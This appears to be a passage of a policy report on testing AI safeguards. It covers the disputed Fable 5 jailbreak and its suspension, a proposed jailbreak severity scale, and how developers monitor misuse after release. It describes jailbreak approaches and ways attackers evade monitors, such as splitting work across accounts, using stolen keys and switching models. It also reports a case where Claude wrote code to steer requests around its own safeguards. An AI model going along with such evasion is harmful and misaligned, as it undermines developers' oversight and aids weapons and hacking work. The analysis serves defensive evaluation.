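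The developer already knows roughly what a thief could do with the model's weights from capability tests run without safeguards, but those tests don't measure the chance of a theft. To estimate that, a developer can hire a team to break into its network, or give the team an ordinary employee's access, and see whether it can copy a harmless file stored with the same protection as the weights. The useful results are how far the team gets and how long the company takes to notice. Public results of this kind are hard to find. Developers have good reasons to keep the details private, but without at least a summary, outsiders can't weigh the risk of theft against the risk of a jailbreak.

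### When a result goes out of date

A safeguard test covers one version of a model, with the filters and tools it had at the time. Developers often change all of these. CybersecAsia reports that OpenAI added new layers of detection in GPT-5.6 after the UK institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and that Anthropic gave Fable 5 a new classifier after researchers found a jailbreak soon after its launch. After each change, the earlier results no longer described the product people were using. A new tool can matter as much as a new filter, since a model that gains the ability to browse the web or run programs may complete tasks it could previously only describe.

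An unchanged model can also become more dangerous when other models are released. In the 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus succeeded 4% of the time when Jones and colleagues paired it with Llama 2 13B, and 43% when they paired it with the larger Llama 2 70B. If only the smaller Llama had existed when Anthropic tested Claude, the release of the larger one would have raised Claude's success rate about tenfold. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to keep red-teaming a model in combination with others for as long as it is in use.

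Attackers can move to a new model quickly. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A red team that needs two weeks to test a new model would finish thirteen days after a shift like that.

A patient group also gets a fresh chance with every version. Suppose that a developer changes its product every two months, and that each version has a 10% chance of containing a gap the group can use. Over two years the group sees twelve versions, and if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one has such a gap is:

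1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72, or 72%

These numbers are invented, but they show why passing most tests isn't enough to stop someone who can save unanswered questions for a release with weak safeguards.

Testers could deal with part of this by rerunning the same attacks after every change to the model, its filters or its tools, and publishing the date and version with each result. OpenAI already tries old jailbreaks on new models before release, and SecureBio repeats its biology prompts between releases. Because developers block the attacks they know about, testers would also have to keep adding new attacks and the newest partner models. No one appears to publish regular results from such a test.

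## Judging a reported bypass and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after tests in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. Three days later it switched the model off for every customer, because the US government had learned of a way around the safeguards and restricted who could use the model. Anthropic and the government agreed that researchers had got the model to produce something it would normally refuse. They disagreed about how dangerous that was, and the industry had no common scale for measuring it.

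### From launch to return

The bypass came from Amazon researchers. According to Fortune (2026), which spoke to more than half a dozen people involved, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by phone with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. On Friday 12 June, after that call, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the model off the market. The Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

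Anthropic received an export control order at 5:21 pm that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

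On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

### What the bypass achieved

The most detailed public account of the research comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has advised the US government on export controls. She wrote that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but produced patches when the researchers simply asked it to fix the code. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers then turned the patches into test scripts by hand. They used only publicly known flaws and flaws they had planted. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the paper discussed no new flaws in real code (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

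Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers no capability they didn't already have. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic therefore classed the bypass as minor, meaning that it allowed only requests that are probably harmless but that Fable 5 blocks as a safety margin.

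The exploit code doesn't fit that description well. Anthropic did not mention the code on 12 June, when it described the technique as finding a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block exploit development, and its exception for flaws that other models can find doesn't extend to exploits. So the bypass produced at least one result Anthropic meant to prevent, though the exploit was probably of little use to anyone.

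The comparison with weaker models has a larger gap, because it can't show whether the same request would have brought out abilities that only Fable 5 has. The flaws in the report were easy to find, and every model did well on them. A tester could have collected, for example, 50 flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't, then asked Fable 5 to fix the code that contained them. If it fixed none, Anthropic's description would be right, but if it fixed 40, the officials would have been right to worry, however harmless Amazon's own examples were. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but the tests it described covered only the flaws in the report, not harder ones.

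The administration said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, said that neither that partner nor the government accepted Anthropic's view that the jailbreak wasn't serious. He found this view hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier warnings about how dangerous Mythos was. He has a point, because a company that keeps a model from the public over its hacking ability should expect officials to treat any hole in the safeguards as urgent. But he assumes that the bypass unlocked that ability, which was the question in dispute. According to Anthropic, the order gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders had no technical case to examine.

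Tom's Hardware also carried a report that a Chinese group had gained access to the model. If true, that could justify urgent action regardless of Amazon's findings, but the published accounts of Amazon's research provide no evidence for or against the report.

Almost nobody could check either side's claims. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Moussouris said she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, and her copy came from Anthropic. Two weeks after the order, CNAS still described the bypass's severity as contested. The number of reports is also unclear, because CNAS refers to researchers at Amazon "and several other companies", while Anthropic describes only Amazon's report.

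Later, Anthropic reported that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is some evidence of their strength, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. But it is a general opinion relayed by the company that built the safeguards, and it doesn't cover what the bypass could have achieved.

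Based on the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about what Amazon's researchers obtained. It is still unknown whether they had found a small gap or a large one.

### Whether Anthropic refused to fix it

Sacks said that the government had warned Anthropic and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that, before the demand, the government had given no sign that it saw Fable 5 as a national security threat.

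Both accounts could be true if Sacks meant the warning with the 90-minute deadline. Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in that time, so in practice it had to either withdraw the model or defy the request. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. It therefore seems fair to say that Anthropic refused to withdraw the model, but much less fair to say that it refused to fix the flaw, since it had a fix ready by 30 June.

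This judgment could change depending on when Amazon first told Anthropic about the bypass, which was still unclear on 15 June, according to Fortune. The complaint that Anthropic did nothing is weak if it first heard on Friday afternoon. It is stronger if Anthropic had known since launch day, because it then had three days to start work or restrict the affected requests.

Anthropic also objected to the government's standard, arguing that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all releases of leading models if the same rule applied to every company. The UK AI Security Institute's findings support this. By December 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks, which are far more serious than narrow ones, in every system it had tested. But some jailbreaks may still justify a recall, and a government that wants the power to recall dangerous models needs a way to tell which ones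 do.

### What the patch gained and what it cost

Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to be too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier is triggered, Fable 5 sends the request to Opus 4.8.

According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could find the flaws described in Amazon's report and write the same exploit. An attacker blocked by the new classifier could therefore use Opus 4.8 instead and lose almost nothing on those examples. If Anthropic was right that the bypass was minor, the classifier made the public barely any safer. If the government was right, the classifier protects the public much more, because it stops people from using an innocent-looking request to reach abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

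Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but its announcement doesn't give a figure. Even a small increase could affect many people, because fixing code is one of the most common requests to such a model. To illustrate with invented numbers, if users made two million such requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged an extra one in 200, an extra 10,000 harmless requests would go to a weaker model each day.

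Moussouris had predicted this kind of trade-off. She told the Washington Examiner that nobody could stop the technique without making models worse at finding bugs and writing tests for patches. Security staff need those abilities to keep up with attackers.

The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in the report. An attacker can change the wording or divide the work differently, and Trajectory Labs took five days to revive its browser attack after an earlier change. A more useful test would have people who know the technique, but have not seen the new classifier, write their own variations. Anthropic could then publish the share of these variations that the classifier blocks, along with the share of ordinary repair requests it blocks, so that outsiders could judge whether the protection justifies the loss of legitimate use.

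### Two other claims

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who posts as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny published screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what was supposedly the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Anthropic denied that Pliny had jailbroken its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information.

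Outsiders can check the second half of that denial more easily than the first, because a chemist can compare a screenshot with a textbook. But a screenshot doesn't prove which model wrote an answer, particularly when Fable 5 passes sensitive requests to Opus 4.8, and only Anthropic has the records. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's statement that a wider review of recent use found no sign of anyone getting past the safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

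Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic reserved the term for attacks that get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It described Pliny's method as coaxing the model to continue after a refusal, which works on nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers running. Anthropic's definition is a sensible way to judge danger, but the model's training to refuse is also a safeguard, and someone who gets around it has learned something about the system even if the classifiers would stop the worst requests.

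The other claim came from 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and keeps a catalogue of them. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks from the catalogue worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. If 0DIN ran the same tests on all three models, the 88% drop from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is strong evidence of progress.

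That condition may not hold. Hall writes that 0DIN completed its run before Anthropic suspended the model, but also that the suspension cut the testing short, making 11 a minimum. If 0DIN had tried only part of its catalogue, the comparison with 91 exaggerates the improvement. Hall doesn't say how large the catalogue is, what the 11 jailbreaks obtained, or how often each one worked. 0DIN also sells a scanner based on this kind of testing. The 30 public jailbreaks that failed before the launch don't contradict 0DIN's result, because they came from a different collection and the testers may have defined success differently.

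Hall blames Pliny's post for the suspension. Accounts from Anthropic, Fortune and the Wall Street Journal all point to Amazon's research instead, and Anthropic had seen the report that it believed led to the order.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

After the dispute, Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had begun drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A rater scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

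| Criterion | What gives a high score | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers significantly speed up even expert hackers | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
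| Discoverability | Anyone can find it online | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The rater adds the four scores and converts the total to a level from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical". Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the rater stops there and assigns CJS-0.

Raters can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it if, for example, the developer has no quick fix, the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another, or it has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. This rule stops a developer from lowering the level after it is calculated, but the developer can still choose low scores for the calculation.

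*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A prompt that anyone can find online gets CJS-4 if it disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, while help with a basic database attack that common tutorials already teach gets CJS-0.

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would also score CJS-0, because other models could do everything it achieved. On the government's account, the capability gain was above zero, and two other scores would then be high because the technique took little skill and newspapers had described it by 15 June. The two sides therefore disagree almost entirely about capability gain. They couldn't have settled that by using the scale, but they would have known which experiment to run.

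### When the baseline moves

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. In its example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool can, so the gain is large and the jailbreak gets a high level. Today the same finding would get only CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and the gain is therefore zero.

This is the right comparison for deciding whether to withdraw one model. Taking Fable 5 away from everyone does little good if attackers can get the same help from Haiku 4.5. The comparison also gives developers a reason to start by fixing the jailbreaks that would change what attackers can do.

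The same rule could hide a growing danger, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers using public tools can automate 20 of the 100 steps in a serious attack. Someone then jailbreaks a new model that can automate 25. The gain is only five steps, so the jailbreak gets a low level. Other companies soon release models that can do the same, so 25 becomes the baseline, and the next jailbreak again adds five. After eight rounds, attackers can automate 60 steps, even though every jailbreak was rated low.

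A company that releases a capable model that will answer anything lowers the capability gain of jailbreaks on every other company's model, which gives those companies less reason to fix them. Raters also have to decide whether a rival model counts as an available tool if an attacker would have to jailbreak it first. If it does, two companies with equally weak safeguards could each cite the other's model to get a capability gain score of zero.

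Log4Shell is also a favorable example, because software makers issued patches and scanners can now detect it. When only other AI models can find a flaw, one more model may add nothing while most affected systems remain unprotected.

Developers could deal with much of this by publishing two scores. One would compare the jailbroken model with today's tools, to help decide how urgently to respond. The other would compare it with the tools available on a fixed date, such as January 2025, to show how far the total had risen.

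### Adding up the scores

Adding the four scores treats them as interchangeable, which suits some attackers better than others. Suppose that each criterion runs from 0 to 4:

| Invented jailbreak | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt shared online that mostly helps beginners | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| A secret method that gives expert-level help | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

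The shared prompt gets the higher total, which may be correct for a company worried about thousands of casual attackers, but the order should be reversed for one worried about a state. A well-resourced group can spend months finding a method and pay people with the skill to use it, so the two obstacles that lower the second jailbreak's score would hardly stop such a group. A rater could raise the final level, but only after noticing the problem. It would be simpler to score each jailbreak separately for a casual attacker and a well-resourced one.

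CNAS proposed four criteria a few days before Anthropic published its draft. Three resemble Anthropic's: how many requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people can obtain the method. The fourth is depth, or whether the jailbreak works for one answer, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. The UK AI Security Institute's attack on Fable 5 worked far better for single answers than for long tasks, a difference that depth would have captured.

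0DIN's scoring system counts how many models and companies a technique affects. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* explains that a method is more dangerous if it defeats ten models than if it defeats one. Anthropic's scale could give the opposite result. If one method defeated ten equally capable models, a rater who treated nine of them as available tools would find no capability gain in the tenth.

### Whether it would work for biology

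Anthropic wrote the scale for hacking, and some of its criteria would be misleading in biology. One criterion, ease of weaponization, covers how much skill a person needs with AI models. A hacker can sometimes run a model's output immediately, but someone with a correct biological procedure still has to carry it out in a laboratory. A jailbreak that works on the first try could score high on ease even though most people who used it would fail to carry out the procedure.

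Scoring a jailbreak by its breadth could also understate the danger. In hacking, a technique that reveals only one flaw does limited damage, and Anthropic gives it a zero for breadth. But a group making a biological weapon might have solved every stage except one, and a jailbreak that reliably answered questions about that stage would be extremely dangerous even though it was narrow.

Capability gain is a sensible measure in both fields, but it is much harder to assess in biology. A tester can compare models on a software flaw by running them all on the same code within a day. Laboratory trials can take months, and developers can't leave a jailbreak unrated for that long, so they would have to rely on expert judgment and question sets. When the experts disagree, developers would have to give the jailbreak the higher of two plausible levels. The baseline also changes differently in biology,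 because nobody can patch the human body as software makers patched Log4Shell.

Anthropic's arrangements for reporting jailbreaks also focus mainly on hacking. Alongside the scale, it opened a programme that lets anyone submit a hacking jailbreak for Fable 5. The programme pays nothing, but researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises this openness, attributes it to pressure from the suspension, and calls for a similar channel for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks.

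### Who decides the score

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how fast to respond to new jailbreaks. For the most severe ones, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. A developer has to make these quick judgments itself, because it has the records and can change the classifiers. But the developer avoids an embarrassing recall if the score is low, so someone else should be able to challenge the result.

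CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on models from several companies, and rate its severity. Trying variants would address the main gap in the public evidence about Amazon's bypass. Testing several companies' models would give a baseline that doesn't depend on the accused company's experiments.

The government would not be a neutral judge either, because the department that houses CAISI issued the June order. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House chose not to publish its testing framework. If officials used that framework to rate a jailbreak, a company could not tell whether they had made a mistake. It might work better for the developer and the government to score each serious jailbreak separately and, once the vulnerability is fixed, publish both scores with the reasons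 for any difference. An outside panel with access to the full report could then settle cases where the scores differ by more than one level.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that Anthropic modelled its proposal for scoring jailbreaks on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in software. A flaw in a particular version of a program stays the same, so anyone with a copy can reproduce it and question its score. Anthropic, however, can change Fable 5's classifiers overnight, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the attack. A jailbreak score would therefore need a date and a saved copy of the safeguards that a second rater could test.

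By November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, had proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the proposal as grading jailbreaks by how much capability attackers gain, how widely the technique works and how easily they can deploy it. The industry body's backing makes companies more likely to use the same terms, but a company that rates its own jailbreaks can still disagree with a government about the score, as Anthropic did in June.

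## Watching for misuse after release

No developer can count on blocking every attack, so developers also watch how people use their models and try to stop the misuse they find. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it suspects that no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, and it thinks people will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. It therefore tried to ensure that developing one takes a great deal of resources, and it relies on monitoring to detect and shut down attacks that succeed.

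A classifier that blocks answers has to work immediately, and each false alarm interrupts a customer. A monitor can take longer and process more text, and its false alarms mostly take up reviewers' time. But the attacker may already have the answer by the time the monitor reacts, and closing the account doesn't undo that. Monitoring is therefore much better at stopping a project that takes weeks than at stopping a single dangerous reply.

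### Keeping the data

A monitor can't link a conversation to earlier ones that the developer has deleted. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it therefore applied the same 30-day storage as for Mythos 5, even to business customers with no-storage agreements, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work, and the UK institute's automated attack needed more than 600,000 queries. Espionage and extortion campaigns also become visible only across many requests.

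By default, no Anthropic employee can read stored conversations. If automated systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days. If a group spread its questions over a year, a few flagged conversations might therefore remain without the innocent-looking ones that would explain them.

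Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models on these terms. OpenAI offered them an alternative in August, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two approaches. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across a customer's conversations. The content stays either on the customer's computers or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer can decrypt. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert.

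Anthropic then designed a similar system with more than 100 customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the customer can store the data and that alerts go to the customer's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, until that system is ready, eligible customers may use even Fable 5.2 for internal work with no data stored, but the classifiers that block requests stay on.

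Alerting the customer makes sense if a thief has stolen its login details, but if the customer is a front for a weapons programme, the alert goes to the attacker. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement what happens when a customer ignores an alert. OpenAI's design is better in this respect because OpenAI also gets a signal and can act on it, although its staff would have to judge the customer without seeing the conversation. OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's no-storage terms to investigate a severe risk, but it promises advance written notice, which would warn a guilty customer.

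Attackers already exploit no-storage terms. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform used a no-storage service to hide the virologists' questions.

### A hundred thousand false alarms

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have 100 million conversations a day with a model, and 10 of them are dangerous. A detector catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 10 dangerous conversations a day and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 10,000 is real. Anthropic's classifiers of January 2026 refused 0.05% of real traffic, so the assumed false alarm rate is not especially pessimistic.

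If a reviewer needs five minutes per alert, 100,000 alerts a day would require more than 1,000 people working eight hours each. Each reviewer would see a dangerous conversation about once in 100 working days, and might well have stopped paying attention by then. A more sensitive detector would hardly help, because raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would catch only one more dangerous conversation every ten days.

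The developer needs to remove false alarms before a person sees them. It could have a larger model reread each flagged conversation, then check what else the account has done. Suppose the larger model passes on 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, and the account check passes on 90% and 5%:

| Stage (invented numbers) | Dangerous conversations left | Harmless conversations left |
|---|---|---|
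| All conversations in a day | 10 | About 100 million |
| After the first detector | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| After the larger model | 9.4 | 1,000 |
| After the account check | 8.5 | 50 |

A few people can read 58 conversations a day with care, and about one in seven is now dangerous. But the system misses 1.5 dangerous conversations a day, or about 560 a year. The larger model may also do worse, because the harmless conversations it receives are the ones another detector has already wrongly flagged. If it flagged 10% of these, reviewers would get 500 false alarms a day, which a developer could still handle.

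Account history is most useful when a project takes many conversations. Suppose an attacker needs 40 conversations in a month and disguises them so that the detector flags only 10%. If reviewers examine every account with at least three flags, they will examine 78% of such attackers. An innocent user with 40 conversations has about one chance in 100,000 of getting three flags, so among 50 million such users, reviewers would examine about 500.

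That calculation assumes that each flag is independent of the last. A virologist's work may look suspicious nearly every day, so the rule separates attackers from programmers much better than from virologists.

The rule is also slow. On average, the third flag would come at the thirtieth conversation, when the attacker has three quarters of what they wanted. An attacker who spreads the 40 conversations evenly over 20 accounts would never get three flags on any account, because each would have only two conversations.

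Developers therefore look for what accounts have in common. Anthropic traced one reseller's logins to relay computers also used by a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. OpenAI tied more than 15,000 accounts to a single campaign to copy its models, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

Linking accounts in this way requires information about every user. In the invented example, a developer that stores 30 days of conversations holds three billion of them to find 300.

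### From a flag to a ban

SC Media reports that when activity looks unsafe, OpenAI may block the answer, send the request to a weaker model or refer the case for enforcement. People and automated systems then weigh how severe the behaviour is and whether the user has repeated it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a longer process for serious cases. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, if possible, who the user is. They ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve the classifiers, and warn governments and other companies when relevant.

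When a group uses several accounts, investigators have to decide when to ban them. Closing the first suspicious account at once may stop some harm, but it may also alert the rest of the group before investigators have found its other accounts. The group can carry on working while investigators wait.

Bans may not stop an organised group for long. Anthropic's investigation of the virologists' platform began when a classifier blocked a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, helped take down the relay networks and told other AI companies and governments. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities.

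The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and added a test that failed if Claude received a question it would normally reject. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator had presented the task as fixing excessive refusals. The classifiers were evidently an obstacle, but the virologists could get round them by changing models.

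When OpenAI acted against a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, it also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Blocking registrations makes it harder to return, but less so for a group with a steady supply of false identities.

Warnings matter because each company may see only part of an operation. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to let the government test the safeguards built in response.

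### Two campaigns in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and demand ransoms. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

In mid-September, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be the Chinese state-sponsored campaign against about 30 organisations. It spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them, and made the case public in November.

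The campaign shows why it is hard to decide which flags matter. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The state-sponsored group got the maximum risk score of 100, although it had used 30 known attack techniques, fewer than several accounts with low risk scores. The group stood out because it had set up Claude Code to scan networks, steal login details and move between machines without waiting for instructions. A monitor that counted suspicious techniques would have ranked the group with much less dangerous users.

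The best single warning sign was a request for help moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Accounts that made this request had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 overall. But only 54 of the 832 accounts made it, so a monitor that checked only for this request would have missed most of them.

Pre-release tests would not have predicted either campaign if they resembled Anthropic's classifier bounties at the time, which did not cover hacking. Anthropic ran hacking bounties for Fable 5 the following year.

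### The cases of 2026

Anthropic published its most detailed set of cases in September 2026. They cover activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Operation | Scale | What Anthropic reports about timing | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | No dates | Not explained |
| Extortion by suspected members of the ShinyHunters group | Several large thefts, one of which reached data from thousands of organisations through one software supplier | About three weeks on one stolen key | Not explained |
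| A French-speaking activist | 42 targets, at least 14 of them breached | A month on stolen keys | Not explained |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Three rocket and missile programmes | No dates | Investigations into suspected weapons work |
| The virologists' platform | Dozens of researchers | Operator back within days of the ban | A classifier blocked a request |

Some of these attackers moved too fast for a monitor that needs days to detect a pattern. One extortionist went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another took tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

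The stolen keys also make the requests look to a monitor as if they come from an honest company with a long, clean record. The activist switched between keys so that the attacks blended in with the key owners' normal traffic.

The Yemeni engineers used Claude to write guidance software. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all, partly because the engineers hid the purpose of the software and split the work across sessions. They test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic then banned their accounts, but they had already built simulation tools that work offline, which they could keep using without Claude.

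Anthropic's biology cases show where its classifiers' coverage ends. The classifiers blocked the chikungunya work on Claude, but two researchers who redesigned venoms and toxins worked largely unimpeded. Anthropic had built the classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons, not to keep specialists from studying new toxins. Another user had Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. A red team that attacked only the subjects the classifiers cover could have found no weakness and still missed these cases.

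Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos models, whose hacking safeguards had been through the company's most demanding tests. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 had been available for only about two months of the period, and attackers could still use the less protected Opus models. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

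OpenAI's main recent cases concern propaganda. In October 2026 it banned accounts belonging to a Russian group that ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that the centre's local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). At the same time, OpenAI banned an Iranian operation that had placed almost 100 articles under invented names.

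The Russian group mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. A monitor trained to recognise propaganda would have found little in most of those exchanges. The reports gave OpenAI an unusual view of the whole operation, but the operators may have exaggerated its success because they were describing their own work to a superior.

Google publishes threat reports too. Anthropic cites one from earlier in 2026 that tracks attempts to copy AI models. Tests for harmful answers would not cover these attempts.

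### What threat reports leave out

A developer can describe only the misuse it has found. Guru and colleagues report that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample is weak evidence of how common misuse is.

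Developers can use outside reports to estimate how much misuse their monitors miss. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. The operation was broadcasting daily on a radio station. If journalists, victims and other companies reported 40 such operations in a year, and the developer's monitors had already flagged 10 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 25%. The true rate could be higher or lower, because outsiders notice some kinds of operation more easily than others. Developers already have the records to make this estimate and could publish it.

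No developer can monitor an open-weight model on someone else's computer. One Chinese researcher used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences and connected that software to another model on an internal network. Anthropic could see how the researcher used Claude but not necessarily what the other model did. If attackers move from closed models to open-weight ones, the number of cases in threat reports may fall while misuse rises.

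Threat reports also understate the benefit of safeguards, because an attacker who gives up after three refusals leaves almost nothing to investigate. When Zhipu stopped using Fable, the developer saw it leave and knew why, which is rare. But Zhipu then used other models, so counting this as a prevented attack would overstate the safeguards' benefit.

### Planting attackers on ordinary accounts

No developer appears to publish the share of misuse that its monitors catch, or the usual time between a user's first harmful request and a ban. OpenAI has published a target for one part of that time. After its models broke into Hugging Face, it designed a monitoring system to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting "concerning activity", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The target does not cover how long misuse goes undetected.

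A developer could measure the whole process by planting attackers. It would hire people to pursue harmful projects through ordinary accounts, without telling the staff who review alerts. Some would use one account, some would use many, and some would use an honest customer's key with that customer's permission. The developer would then record:

- how many of the attackers it caught
- how long each one worked before the ban
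- how much of the project each had finished by then
- how many honest accounts it banned by mistake

The third measure is the most useful, because a ban after two days is a success if the attacker has 5% of the answers by then but a failure if the attacker has 95%. The attackers should also come back under new names after a ban, as the operator of the virologists' platform did, because banning them again may be harder than banning them the first time.

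An unreleased model has no ordinary traffic to hide attackers in, so the developer could instead run the new monitors on its current model and plant the attackers there. It could also insert the attackers' conversations into stored traffic, which would be cheaper and safer but would not test how quickly staff respond or how attackers adapt.

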